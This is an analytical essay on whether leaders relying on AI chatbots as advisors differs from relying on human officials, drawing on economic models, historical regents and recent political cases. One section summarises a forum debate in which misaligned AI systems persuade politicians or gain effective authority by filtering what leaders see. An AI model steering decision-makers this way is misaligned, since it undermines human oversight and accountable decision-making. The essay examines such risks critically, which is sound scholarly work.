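# Whether relying on AI advisors differs in kind from relying on human advisors

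## Advice, authority and the leaders who now consult chatbots

Presidents, ministers, military commanders and chief executives make more decisions than they can study themselves, so officials, aides, lawyers and outside experts gather the facts, choose which to pass on and often recommend a course of action. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some leaders have also put questions to chatbots, and others read papers that their staff wrote with a chatbot's help. Some people see a chatbot as one more advisor, because leaders have always acted on advice they could not fully check, from people who chose what to tell them. Others think AI advice is different in kind, because it comes faster, persuades better, is harder to inspect, has no real rivals and can reach many decision-makers from a single source.

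Here, a leader is a person with the recognised right to make a decision that binds others. An advisor is a person or system that informs or recommends but has no right to decide. Suppose a health minister must decide whether to close a rural hospital, receives a single briefing, and signs whatever it recommends. She is the leader, and the official who wrote the briefing is her advisor. Reliance means letting advice change what one believes or does, to any extent, so a minister who argues with the briefing and moves slightly towards its conclusion has relied on it. Deference is the extreme of reliance, in which the leader adopts the advice without judging it, as the minister who signs whatever the briefing recommends does. Her advisor also filters, because he chooses what she sees, in what order and in what words. A briefing that opens with the hospital's deficit and leaves ambulance times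 to an annex can determine her decision even if every sentence in it is true.

### When the advisor knows more

Economists call the minister's difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal depends on an agent to act or find things out for her, but the agent knows more than she does and may want something different. The minister benefits from an official who knows more but shares her aims, and she can easily overrule one whose aims differ but who knows nothing she doesn't. The problem arises when he both knows more and wants something else, because she would need the knowledge she asked him for to detect a slanted briefing. Waiting for results is only a limited help, since if the hospital closes, nobody sees what would have happened had it stayed open. Bias is a consistent gap between the outcome the advice favours and the outcome she would want if fully informed. It can occur without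 lying or even intent, since an official who has spent his career in hospital finance may sincerely give deficits too much weight.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Real authority can pass to an advisor while the person being advised keeps formal authority.

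Their model shows when it passes. The minister faces several options, at least one of them disastrous, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. With probability E she studies the file well enough to know which option is best for her, and takes it. If she has not done so, the official knows the options with probability e and proposes his own favourite, which with probability α also serves her. She does better to accept than to leave the file alone, and so his preference decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. If the best option is worth 1 to her, she can expect

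E + (1 − E)eα

before counting the effort of study. Take some invented numbers. She masters one file in ten, the official knows the answer in eight out of ten, and nine times in ten his favourite suits her. He then effectively decides 72 per cent of the files and she decides 10 per cent, while the other 18 per cent stand still because neither of them knows enough. Her expected return is about 0.75, against 0.10 if she signed only what she had studied herself. On these numbers, signing unread is the sensible policy.

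Good advice weakens her reasons for checking. Extra study is worth 1 − eα to her per unit of E, which is 0.28 with this official and would be 1 with no advisor. The better informed and better disposed the advisor, the less she gains from keeping up the ability to overrule him, so her own reasonable choices gradually shift effective authority to him. Aghion and Tirole also assume that she knows α, and a minister who has to guess it from past briefings is in a worse position.

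Suppose a minister signs a briefing that recommends closing a hospital. If she would also have signed one that recommended keeping it open, her advisor effectively made the decision. How often she agrees with her advisor does not show who decides, because a minister who weighs every briefing and finds it sound will sign as many as one who reads none. Royal favourites and grey eminences held effective authority in this sense, and one can ask the same question about a leader who consults a chatbot.

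### What a chatbot is

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok is an interface to a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the program predicts well across an enormous body of text. Much of the model's knowledge and many of its leanings come from this stage. In later stages, people or other models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the settings towards what the raters prefer. This makes answers more helpful but can also teach sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model without web search has no information about events after its training ended. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quoted a Wired test in which the free version of ChatGPT, on the morning of 3 January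 2026, returned a flat denial that US forces had captured Venezuela's president. Answers to an identical question can also differ between attempts, as Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler noted in a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. A chatbot's behaviour can also change after release, because the developer can retrain the model and the deployer, the company or agency that offers it to users, can place standing instructions ahead of every question, often where users cannot see them. In May 2025 xAI said that someone had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation, after the chatbot had begun raising South African racial politics in reply to unrelated questions.

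An AI advisor is a large language model, or a system built on one, that a leader or the leader's staff consult before a decision. The principal-agent problem still applies, even without assuming that the model wants anything, because bias is a property of the advice. Advice can be biased by the training text, by raters' preference for a certain tone, or by instructions from a company with its own interests. A minister who replaces her official with a chatbot still faces a bias, α, and may have less information for estimating it.

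### Four leaders who asked

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, is an early documented case of a minister consulting a chatbot. New Scientist obtained his ChatGPT records through a freedom-of-information request and published them in March 2025. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. His department said that the chatbot did not replace the advice he routinely received from officials. The question about businesses comes closest to policy, because an explanation of why firms hold back tends to suggest what a minister should do about it, and he may not consider reasons the answer omits. But nobody has tied any of Kyle's decisions to one of the answers, so the records do not show that effective authority moved to the chatbot.

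Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, if only for a second opinion. According to Euronews's report of the interview, he asks what others have done and whether his government should be thinking the exact opposite. His spokesman added that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that they were used only for general analysis and preliminary assessments.

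Kristersson says he uses chatbots for a second opinion and asks them for the opposite case, which the hospital minister never does. As Sweden's prime minister, he has officials and coalition partners to give him a first opinion, so using chatbots this way could strengthen his control over a decision, though he named no decision that a chatbot had changed. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, was unpersuaded. Euronews quoted her as saying that such a system has no political opinion and only paraphrases views from its training, and that the more one relies on it for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence. Her worry is about gradual change over years, which a single interview can neither confirm nor rule out.

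South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, responded to critics by publishing a chatbot's answer. On 2 October 2026 his government had opened a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, part of a reform that stripped prosecutors of their independent investigative powers. On 20 October the agency's chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by Lee. Heads of investigative bodies had by custom stayed away from these meetings, and the opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his party. The next day Lee posted Gemini's answer on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answer, which UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026) reproduced in Korean, cited Article 11 of the Government Organization Act, under which the president directs and supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies, and called the objection sophistry. It reads like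 an argument for one side, and Lee left out the question that had produced it.

Opposition politicians also questioned Gemini. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether an agency chief's attendance at Cabinet meetings could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and received a warning that it could create a perception of compromised independence. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had described regular attendance as inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, who had also obtained an unfavourable answer, accused Lee of framing his question to get the reply he wanted. The answers do not contradict one another, because the law can allow the president to bring an agency chief into Cabinet meetings even if doing so is improper. Each side seems to have asked about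 whichever issue, legality or propriety, favoured its position.

As far as the dates show, effective authority stayed with Lee. He had been calling for investigation chiefs to attend since January, and Kim had already attended when the post went up. The Korea Times' *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (2026) reported that Kim returned on 27 October, so the contrary answers from the same system did not stop Kim from attending either. Lee also had his own reasons. Segye Ilbo's *李 “제미나이에 물어보니 위헌적 억지”… 중수청장·공소청장 국무회의 배석 불가론 반박* reported a separate post in which he pointed out that the heads of the forestry, fire and coast guard services already came to Cabinet, and promised to give no directions on individual cases. His office said he had used Gemini to check facts about the law. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"* reported that Lee himself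 wrote on 22 October that he had quoted it to let critics feel how elementary their error was, not because he did not know the answer.

An earlier remark by Lee may deserve more attention than the post. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that, before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. Whoever or whatever assembles the data does much of the filtering, even when the argument built on it is entirely the leader's.

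TIME reported the case with the highest stakes on 1 October 2026 in *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), which drew on an interview with Donald Trump and accounts from officials. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quoted the passage on Grok. In December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting, and Trump spent hours asking the chatbot about his presidency and legacy. US forces were then striking Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of carrying drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. According to an unnamed official who was present, Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and crowds celebrated. Officials said that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

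Euronews soon asked in a headline, *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026), but the evidence that he did is thin. Trump asked Grok for a forecast and got one, but the answer is known only through one official's paraphrase. As Știrile Pro TV observed, TIME's account does not show Grok recommending a capture.

He had plenty of other advice, much of it earlier. By 15 October 2025 he had publicly confirmed authorising covert CIA operations in Venezuela, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026). On 4 November he met his vice-president, secretary of state and two senior aides, with forcing Maduro from power on the agenda, according to Chris Whipple's Vanity Fair profile of the White House chief of staff, reposted by a user in the forum thread *Anyone have the Susie Wiles interview?*. Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea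 împotriva lui Maduro* reports that, around the time of Musk's visit, the administration was preparing scenarios for the period after Maduro.

Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) records Trump announcing that the raid happened "at my direction". This establishes his formal authority but is little evidence of who held effective authority. To show that effective authority had moved to Grok, one would need reason to think he would have called off the operation if Grok had predicted riots, and TIME's account gives none. If Grok's answer had any effect, it probably reassured him about one consideration among many, which is reliance but far from deference.

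Two details of the meeting matter for whatever Trump asks next: the owner of the company that can change Grok's behaviour was there when Trump consulted it, and Trump gave the chatbot high marks for a forecast that most people who followed Venezuelan politics could have made. A leader who trusts an advisor more after one easy success is likely to overestimate α. It is unclear how much Trump consults chatbots now. The Korea Times reported that when reporters on Air Force One asked how he uses AI, he said he did not want to tell them.

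### Advice that arrives through staff

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, does not follow his example. Neither she nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used ChatGPT or any other AI chatbot for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to a reply to an April 2026 freedom-of-information request, reported by Tech.eu. Both use AI privately, Narayan for "core research" and background information. For a minister whose job is AI, private background reading must be hard to separate from ministerial business.

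Their government nevertheless expects officials to use AI. Its tool Consult sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. A spokesperson told Tech.eu that AI tools support work that ministers direct, and that ministers make the final decisions. This claim is about formal authority, but sorting 50,000 responses into themes is a form of filtering, and it happens before any minister reads the results.

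The government has said that Consult exists, but leaders can also receive AI-assisted work from their staff with no label on it. The Korea Times reported that the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, issued a summary of an amendment to a defence bill with text from Anthropic's Claude accidentally left in. Luna defended her staff's use of AI. If someone had deleted the stray text, readers would have had no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

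Military staffs use these systems too. Lidovky.cz's *Trump konzultoval únos Madura s Muskovým chatbotem Grok. Je důvtipný, chválil ho* cites American media reports from February 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude in the Venezuelan operation through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, but does not specify what Claude contributed. In June the Pentagon's head of AI said that the military had used Grok to help deploy forces and select targets in the war with Iran, according to Știrile Pro TV. This use is much closer to operational decisions than a president's question about crowds, and it could shape the options presented to a commander who has never used a chatbot.

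The hospital minister could be in the same position. Suppose her official, short of time, has a chatbot draft the briefing and sends it to her under his own name without checking it. If she signs, effective authority over the hospital has passed to whatever shaped the draft, not to the official, and she can still truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that she does not use chatbots for ministerial business.

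## The argument that leaders have always depended on advisors

A sceptic could grant all this and still ask what the hospital minister has lost. If her official had written the briefing himself, she could not have checked it either, and it would have carried his choices and his bias instead. Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. Leaders cannot verify most of what their advisors tell them.
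2. Human advisors filter what leaders see, and they have biases of their own.
3. States have survived this for as long as there have been states.
4. An AI advisor stands in the same position towards a leader as a human advisor does.
5. So AI advisors bring no new kind of problem.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because states survived their human advisors under conditions that limited how far those advisors could steer leaders. Advisors usually had rivals, worked slowly enough for somebody to check them, and could lose their posts. Past survival is reassuring about AI advisors only if these safeguards still work on them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an AI advisor is in the same position. The claims about human advisors are easier to test, because people have been writing about such advisors for five hundred years.

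### Amateurs in charge of experts

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, argued in *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1968) that a political master dealing with trained officials is always a "dilettante facing the expert". He applied this to elected presidents, parliaments, hereditary monarchs and even a whole people voting in referendums. Officials have the advantage because they spend their careers in one field and know the files. Weber thought they add to this advantage by keeping far more secrets than diplomacy or defence requires, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament because it has little power over them.

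Weber illustrates the leader's weakness with Frederick the Great of Prussia, an absolute monarch. Frederick issued furious decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. If Weber is right, Frederick had complete formal authority over serfdom but almost no power to change it. Weber added that a constitutional king often controls his officials better than an absolute monarch does, because other people can criticise the officials at least partly in public, whereas an absolute monarch learns only what his officials tell him. So although every leader is an amateur, some have been much less helpless than others.

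Rulers also found ways to control their advisors. Weber described standing councils in which the responsible experts submitted written opinions, the other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler then approved or rejected the result. This was slow, but it let the ruler use one expert to keep another in check. He could also replace a difficult official with someone hoping for promotion, and an official without private wealth could not easily risk losing his post. Leaders still replace advisors freely. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) cite 92 per cent turnover in the most influential positions during Donald Trump's first presidency.

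Four centuries before Weber, Machiavelli asked in *The Prince* what sort of leader can safely depend on advice. He distinguished minds that understand things for themselves, minds that recognise good judgement in others, and minds that can do neither. A prince with the second kind of mind will manage well enough. He does not need to think of the right policy himself if he can tell his minister's good proposals from the bad ones, and a minister who knows this has little hope of deceiving him. This qualifies the claim that leaders cannot verify what they hear. The hospital minister can't check every briefing, but if she can judge a few well and her official does not know which ones she will pick, he has a reason to be careful with all of them.

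To keep his minister loyal, Machiavelli advised, the prince should give him honours, wealth and a share of responsibility, until he had no reason to want more and good reason to fear any upheaval. Machiavelli thought courts were full of flatterers, so he suggested that the prince choose a few wise people and allow them to speak the truth, though only when asked. The prince should question them about everything, listen patiently and decide by himself. Sycophancy therefore clearly predates AI advisors. Kristersson's habit of asking a chatbot for the opposite view resembles Machiavelli's remedy, since both invite the advisor to disagree.

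Machiavelli saw no remedy for a prince who lacked judgement. Such a prince might be well governed for a time if he happened to hand his affairs to one very able man, but that man would soon take the state from him. Having more advisors would not help, because each would think of his own interests and the prince would be unable to correct or understand them. Machiavelli concluded that good advice comes from the prince's wisdom rather than producing it.

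Both writers support the sceptic's claims that leaders cannot verify most of what they hear and that human advisors are biased and filter information, but neither thought this was harmless. Machiavelli considered it safe only for a leader who kept the ability to judge, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader with a good advisor has less and less reason to maintain that ability.

### Advisors who took over

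States have survived their leaders' dependence on advisors, but a state can survive while its leader loses control of it. Machiavelli warned that an able advisor could take the state from his prince, and several advisors had already done so before he wrote.

The mayor of the palace began as the manager of the Frankish king's household. He could influence who met the king and who received royal land, and nobles followed him because he could reward them. Several kings of the Merovingian dynasty inherited the throne as children, which let the mayors rule for years. Pippin of Herstal won a decisive battle against his rivals in 687, and his descendants held the office after him. His son Charles Martel governed without a king on the throne from 737 until he died in 741. Charlemagne's biographer, Einhard, described the last Merovingians as long-haired figures who gave ambassadors answers that others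 had taught them. Einhard was writing for the family that had deposed them, so he had good reason to make them look feeble, but the years without a king suggest that he did not exaggerate by much.

The mayors held power through land, patronage and armed followers. They left the kings in place because the Franks associated kingship with Merovingian blood. When the mayor Grimoald put his own son on a throne in the mid-seventh century, rivals captured and killed Grimoald. In 751, Charles Martel's son Pippin the Short obtained the pope's approval, deposed Childeric III and sent him to a monastery. By then Pippin's family had held effective authority for more than two generations.

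In Japan the Fujiwara family gained control from a position much closer to an advisor's. From the late ninth century its head often served as *kampaku*, a regent for an adult emperor, and saw state papers before the emperor did. In 887 Emperor Uda tried to give Fujiwara no Mototsune a title that Mototsune took to be purely ceremonial. Mototsune stopped dealing with state business, the government stalled, and the following year Uda gave in and withdrew the edict. The Fujiwara kept their position largely by marrying their daughters to emperors, so the next emperor was usually a Fujiwara grandson and often a child. Their hold weakened after 1068, when an emperor whose mother was not a Fujiwara came to the throne.

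The shoguns fit less well because they were military commanders and had never been mainly advisors. Minamoto no Yoritomo had already won a civil war when the imperial court made him shogun in 1192. With interruptions, shoguns or people acting for them governed most of Japan until 1867, while the emperors in Kyoto still formally appointed them. Force and money kept this arrangement in place. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, controlled the court's income, and in 1615 they issued a code that put study first among the emperor's pursuits. The early shoguns, however, had lost control to their own advisors, the Hōjō family, who from the early thirteenth century governed as regents for shoguns who in theory governed for the emperor.

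Weber argued that advisors can also take over by outlasting the people they advise. The Roman Senate and the Venetian Council began by counselling rulers, but they stayed in place as rulers changed, and in time they often took actual power. An AI system that held a ministry's files and past decisions through five successive ministers would have a similar advantage over each new one.

None of these states collapsed because an advisor had taken over. The Frankish kingdom expanded under Charles Martel and his successors, and Japan still has an emperor from the same dynasty. These cases are reassuring only about the state's survival. A leader deciding how far to rely on an advisor presumably also wants to keep making the decisions, and these rulers lost that power. These are also the cases historians can see most easily, because a list of states that survived bad advice leaves out those that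 fell because of it.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that superior knowledge alone was never enough for advisors to take power from rulers. The mayors of the palace had soldiers and land to give away, the Fujiwara had imperial grandsons, and the shoguns had armies. Weber himself denied that being needed makes anyone powerful, noting that slaves were indispensable in slave economies but had no power. A chatbot has no army, and a minister can cancel a subscription far more easily than Childeric could have dismissed Pippin.

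I think this answer addresses the fear that a chatbot would seize power as Pippin did, but it is weaker against the fear that it would gain effective authority over particular decisions. Frederick's officials had no army of their own, but they controlled what happened to the serfs because they ran the administration he depended on. The Fujiwara drew some of their strength from reading the papers before the emperor did, and a system that summarises a minister's papers before she sees them has the same opportunity. Marriage also made the Fujiwara hard to remove, and a chatbot would be hard to remove if a minister had let her analysts go because it did their work, even though nobody would try to stop her.

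### How much a biased expert can get across

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a leader can learn from an expert whose goals differ slightly from the leader's. Suppose the minister must set an emergency grant for the hospital. The right sum is between nothing and £100 million, and before taking advice she considers every sum in that range equally likely. Her official knows the right sum. She wants to pay exactly that, but he always wants her to pay somewhat more. The excess, as a fraction of the whole range, is his bias, b. For each of them, the loss from missing their preferred sum is proportional to the square of the error, so missing by £20 million is four times as bad as missing by £10 million. He can send her any message without penalty, and she cannot verify it. She then chooses the sum.

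Let b be 0.05, so he wants £5 million too much. He cannot tell her the right sum and have her believe it. If she took his figures at face value, he would add £5 million to them. If she subtracted £5 million to allow for that, he would add £10 million. He can credibly give only a vague figure. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither person gains by changing their behaviour given what the other does, the official in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the right sum. She pays the midpoint of that interval.

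His bias determines how wide the intervals must be. If the right sum lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, he must be indifferent between the lower message and the higher one, since otherwise he would misreport sums close to the boundary. The sum he wants lies b above the boundary, so it has to fall halfway between the two midpoints. This happens only if each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest interval has width w, then N intervals fill the range when

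Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

and because w must be greater than zero, N intervals fit only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b is 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the official has at most three distinguishable messages. "Small" means anything up to £13.3 million, "medium" means from there to £46.7 million, and "large" means anything above that. The minister responds by paying £6.7 million, £30 million or £73.3 million. The intervals get wider towards the top because the official is always tempted to exaggerate, and a vaguer message makes exaggeration less attractive. Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, so nothing the official says is informative and the minister can do no better than pay £50 million every time.

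Even three vague messages reduce her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about £28.9 million without advice to about £12.6 million. But she would do better still by letting him set the grant. He would overpay by £5 million every time, which is less than half her typical error when she hears his advice and then decides. In 2002 work that Park and Squintani build on, Wouter Dessein studied this choice between consulting an expert and handing over the decision. Handing it over can be better when the expert's bias is small and the leader knows its size.

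This helps the sceptic, because the derivation doesn't require the expert to be human. A career in hospital finance or a chatbot's training could produce a bias of 0.05. A chatbot might even be easier to handle. The official in the model anticipates how the minister will interpret him and adjusts what he says. If a chatbot overstated every grant by £5 million and did not adjust to her corrections, she could subtract £5 million and recover the exact sum. She could also measure the overstatement by running the chatbot hundreds of times on old grants whose right size she now knows, which few officials would tolerate.

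However, Crawford and Sobel assume that the leader knows the bias, and most of the reassurance depends on this. Suppose the minister believes that a chatbot favours overpaying by £5 million and lets it set the grant, but it actually favours overpaying by £40 million. Her typical error is £40 million, worse than if she had taken no advice. Testing helps only while the bias stays the same, and a chatbot's bias can change the day after she finishes her tests.

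The sceptic can fairly reply that leaders often don't know their human advisors' biases either. Park and Squintani note that unelected advisors often keep their political leanings confidential, partly because this makes their advice more credible. They therefore also model a leader who doesn't know whether the better-informed of her two advisors shares her aims, but does know how likely it is. They point out that a newly elected leader may discover over time that experienced advisors are closer to her than she expected. The hospital minister can roughly estimate how likely a new official is to share her aims from what she knows about people with his training and career. She has much less to go on with a new version of a chatbot, and what she learned about the old version may not carry over.

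Some of the old ways of keeping an advisor honest also work differently with AI. The honours and riches Machiavelli recommended work on a minister because he has a future to protect. A chatbot has no career, so the nearest equivalent is to reward or punish the company that offers it. The company may correct a bias that annoys a large customer, since it could lose the contract. But it also has other customers and its own interests, and it can only correct a bias that somebody has noticed.

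Weber's account of officialdom offers a closer precedent for advice that a company can redirect. He wrote that a well-ordered administration will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an enemy who occupies a country need only replace the top officials. An advisor that serves whoever controls it is therefore nothing new. But ministers in an occupied country know that someone else has taken charge, while a minister who relies on a chatbot may not know that its instructions have changed.

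### Technical advisors and democracies

In early 2026, Cody Rushing argued on LessWrong, an internet forum with many readers who work on AI risk, that AI systems with aims of their own could talk politicians into damaging decisions. His post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, illustrated this with a story about a politician who comes to distrust a longtime aide. A sceptical commenter replied that he would be surprised if this were a big deal unless AI systems became superhuman at persuasion or decision-making, though he marked his confidence as low.

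He expected AI systems to be in much the same position as human technical advisors. He wrote that such advisors often have different aims from the leader's, and tend to exaggerate the threats their own field studies or to have political biases. Politicians trust them too much or too little. This causes real problems, but it has "not been deadly to democracies". He asked Rushing to name something catastrophic that an AI could convince people of and that human advisors would not have brought about anyway. He also suspected that developers would restrict what their models said on the largest questions, such as whether AI systems are conscious.

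The comparison with technical advisors is a good one, because a minister listening to an epidemiologist or a nuclear engineer is in the position Weber described. But the survival of democracy is a low standard for judging reliance on advisors. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons. American democracy survived that mistake, but a very large number of people died in the war. A leader would want to avoid errors of that size even if they didn't threaten the constitution.

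Rushing answered that misaligned human advisors had done limited damage for two reasons. They struggled to influence many other decision-makers, and the leaders they advised still did nearly all the important thinking about whether the advice was true, what incentives lay behind it and what its critics said. He expected strong AI systems to remove both limits. He pictured something like a chief assistant combined with a highly competent, trusted advisor. It would summarise the leader's documents and conversations, so much of the available information would reach the leader through it.

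His claim about leaders' thinking is too strong if it means that they examined most of the advice they followed, since it can be sensible to sign a good official's briefings unread. It is more plausible as a claim about judging advisors. A leader who cannot assess a forecast of hospital demand can still ask who wrote it, what the writer stands to gain and why a colleague disagrees. Machiavelli wanted this ability in a prince who could not work out policy for himself. Human advisors have generally left this judgment to the leader, or at least had to compete with others to influence it. If the minister asks the chatbot that drafted her briefing to summarise the objections to it and say which objectors are worth hearing, she hands over part of this judgment too.

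When the commenter asked for a specific catastrophe, Rushing said that he had no particular guess and suggested that many decisions, none of them catastrophic alone, might be catastrophic together. This is possible but difficult to test, and bad decisions could also accumulate gradually under human advisors. The claim that AI advisors could influence many leaders at once would better distinguish them from human advisors, because the same bias could then affect all those leaders' decisions.

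The commenter had also conceded that the comparison with technical advisors would fail if events became so strange that leaders had to defer on a massive scale. He thought this might happen because leaders might no longer understand what was going on, even with opposed advisors to help them, and because the simple default actions might become catastrophic. He suggested that the problem would then be how to build AI advisors on policy and strategy that leaders could safely defer to, and he thought it was misleading to call that problem persuasion.

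Rushing and the commenter had been imagining different systems. Rushing's came from tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, at a stage when AI outperforms people at every remote job and makes AI research a hundred times faster. The commenter said he usually thought about somewhat weaker systems, and agreed that with the stronger ones the temptation to defer on every question of strategy would probably be large. They still disagreed about whether to call this persuasion, but much less about whether it would happen. Neither offered evidence about actual leaders, so the exchange is useful mainly for showing how capable AI might have to be before a sceptic changes their mind.

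The commenter's point about default actions shows how a leader could lose control without losing any of her judgement. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister who distrusts her official can always do nothing. If that leaves her no worse off, she can refuse any proposal she expects to do harm. But suppose an epidemic is spreading and a thousand people will die if she does nothing. If she has only one proposal and no time to find another, she should accept it even if she distrusts its source and expects nine hundred people to die under it.

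## What would make the difference one of kind

Rushing and his commenter ended up disagreeing largely about a word, and the wider dispute over AI advisors has a similar problem. People on both sides talk about a difference "in kind" without saying what would count as one, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

People who say that AI advice differs from human advice may mean only that it has more of some property, such as speed. A chatbot drafts a hospital briefing in a minute, while an official needs a week. They may instead mean that past some threshold, a little more of the property abruptly changes the outcome. The strongest claim is that an AI advisor has a property no human advisor could have, such as being the same advisor in two hundred ministries on the same morning.

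It is tempting to treat only the claim about a new property as a claim about kind. An epidemic shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose the health minister has a vaccine that prevents 80 per cent of infections, and she vaccinates a share v of the population. If each case would infect R₀ other people when nobody is immune, then after vaccination each case infects on average

R = R₀(1 − 0.8v)

and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1. For a disease with an R₀ of 2, vaccinating 63 per cent of people is enough. For one with an R₀ of 4 she needs 94 per cent, which is much harder but calls for the same policy. If R₀ is 6, each case still infects 1.2 others after she has vaccinated everybody, and the outbreak grows.

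This last disease differs from the others only in having a higher R₀, yet once R₀ passes 5 the vaccine cannot stop an outbreak, however many doses she buys. She is in much the same position as if a poison in the water were making people ill, since the vaccine does nothing against poison. Either way she needs some other protection, such as isolating the sick or closing the well.

### The same argument about computers

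Philosophers have argued over almost the same question about computers since the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Walter Maner noticed while teaching medical ethics in 1976 that moral problems often changed when computers were involved. He thought some would not have existed without computers, and he proposed a new field to study problems "aggravated, transformed or created" by the technology. His colleague Deborah Johnson agreed that computers gave old problems a new twist, but denied that they had produced any wholly new ones.

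James Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers are more than an improved tool because they can do any task that someone can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. He called this logical malleability. It gives people new choices before they have rules for making them, a situation he called a policy vacuum. He rejected low price and abundance as explanations, since pencils are cheap and abundant too. He also rejected speed, small size and ease of use, because a can opener can improve in all these ways without starting a revolution, though he accepted that they had helped computers spread.

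One of Moor's own examples suggests that he dismissed speed too quickly. In 1984, American television networks used computers to project the winner of the presidential election while people in more than half the states were still voting. Moor observed that the question had changed from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is. Speed caused that change, because a projection can affect votes only if it comes before the last polls close. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick give a more everyday example. People have always asked around about someone they have just met, but a computer can find so much more that the character of the activity may change.

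Maner (1996) argued in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* that some ethical problems are unique to computing. He no longer thought that a problem deserved special status if computers merely aggravated it. He called an issue unique if computers were essential to it, if it exploited some property that only computers have, and if it would not have arisen without them, or not in such an altered form. To test for this, he looked for analogies, and counted a problem as unique if no other kind of machine raises a similar one, so that people cannot carry their moral judgements over from a familiar case.

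In one of Maner's examples, a hospital computer system in Washington broke down on 19 September 1989. It stored the number of days since the start of 1900 in a space that could hold no number above 32,767, and that day the count reached 32,768. Maner thought a car's mileage counter was a poor analogy, because the engine and brakes keep working when the counter runs out of digits and returns to zero. Another example was computerised arbitrage, in which traders profit from brief gaps between the price of shares and the price of contracts to buy them later. Anyone could do the arithmetic by hand, but the prices would have moved before they finished. Maner put speed on his list because the opportunity has a deadline, as an election does.

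Maner accepted only other machines as analogies. That rule would work badly for advice because it excludes human advisors, the closest thing to a chatbot that leaders have experience with. Almost anything a chatbot did would count as unique. It is more useful to compare chatbots with officials, courtiers and experts, and to see whether what leaders learned from handling these advisors applies to chatbots.

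In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson proposed that computers raise new species of traditional moral issues. Ownership is an old issue, but software was an odd thing to own because someone can copy it without taking it from its owner. Lawmakers had to decide whether a program was more like a text, which copyright protects, or a process, which patents protect, and Johnson thought that no right answer existed before they chose. She also distinguished what computers make possible from what they only make easier. Nobody could launch a computer virus before there were computers, whereas a company could always have recorded every sale if it was willing to pay for it. On her account, advice that a leader cannot check is an old problem, and a chatbot brings a new species of it. A minister should recognise the problem but should not assume that the usual remedies will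 fit.

Donald Gotterbarn worried that people were counting too many problems as computer ethics. *Technology as uncharted territory* quotes his remark that if using a computer were enough to make something a problem of computer ethics, robbing someone with a scalpel would be a problem of medical ethics. Similarly, if the hospital minister's official invents a deficit and has a chatbot tidy his grammar, the minister's problem is the official's dishonesty.

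Herman Tavani, who reviewed the debate in 2002, made the point that matters most for advice. According to *Introduction to Cyberethics* (McKinlay, 2017), a summary of his textbook for students, Tavani distinguishes a technology's unique features from unique ethical issues and calls it a fallacy to infer the issues from the features. A chatbot produces advice by predicting text, which no official does. But if it therefore overstates hospital grants by a known amount, the minister can subtract the excess, as she would with an official who habitually exaggerated.

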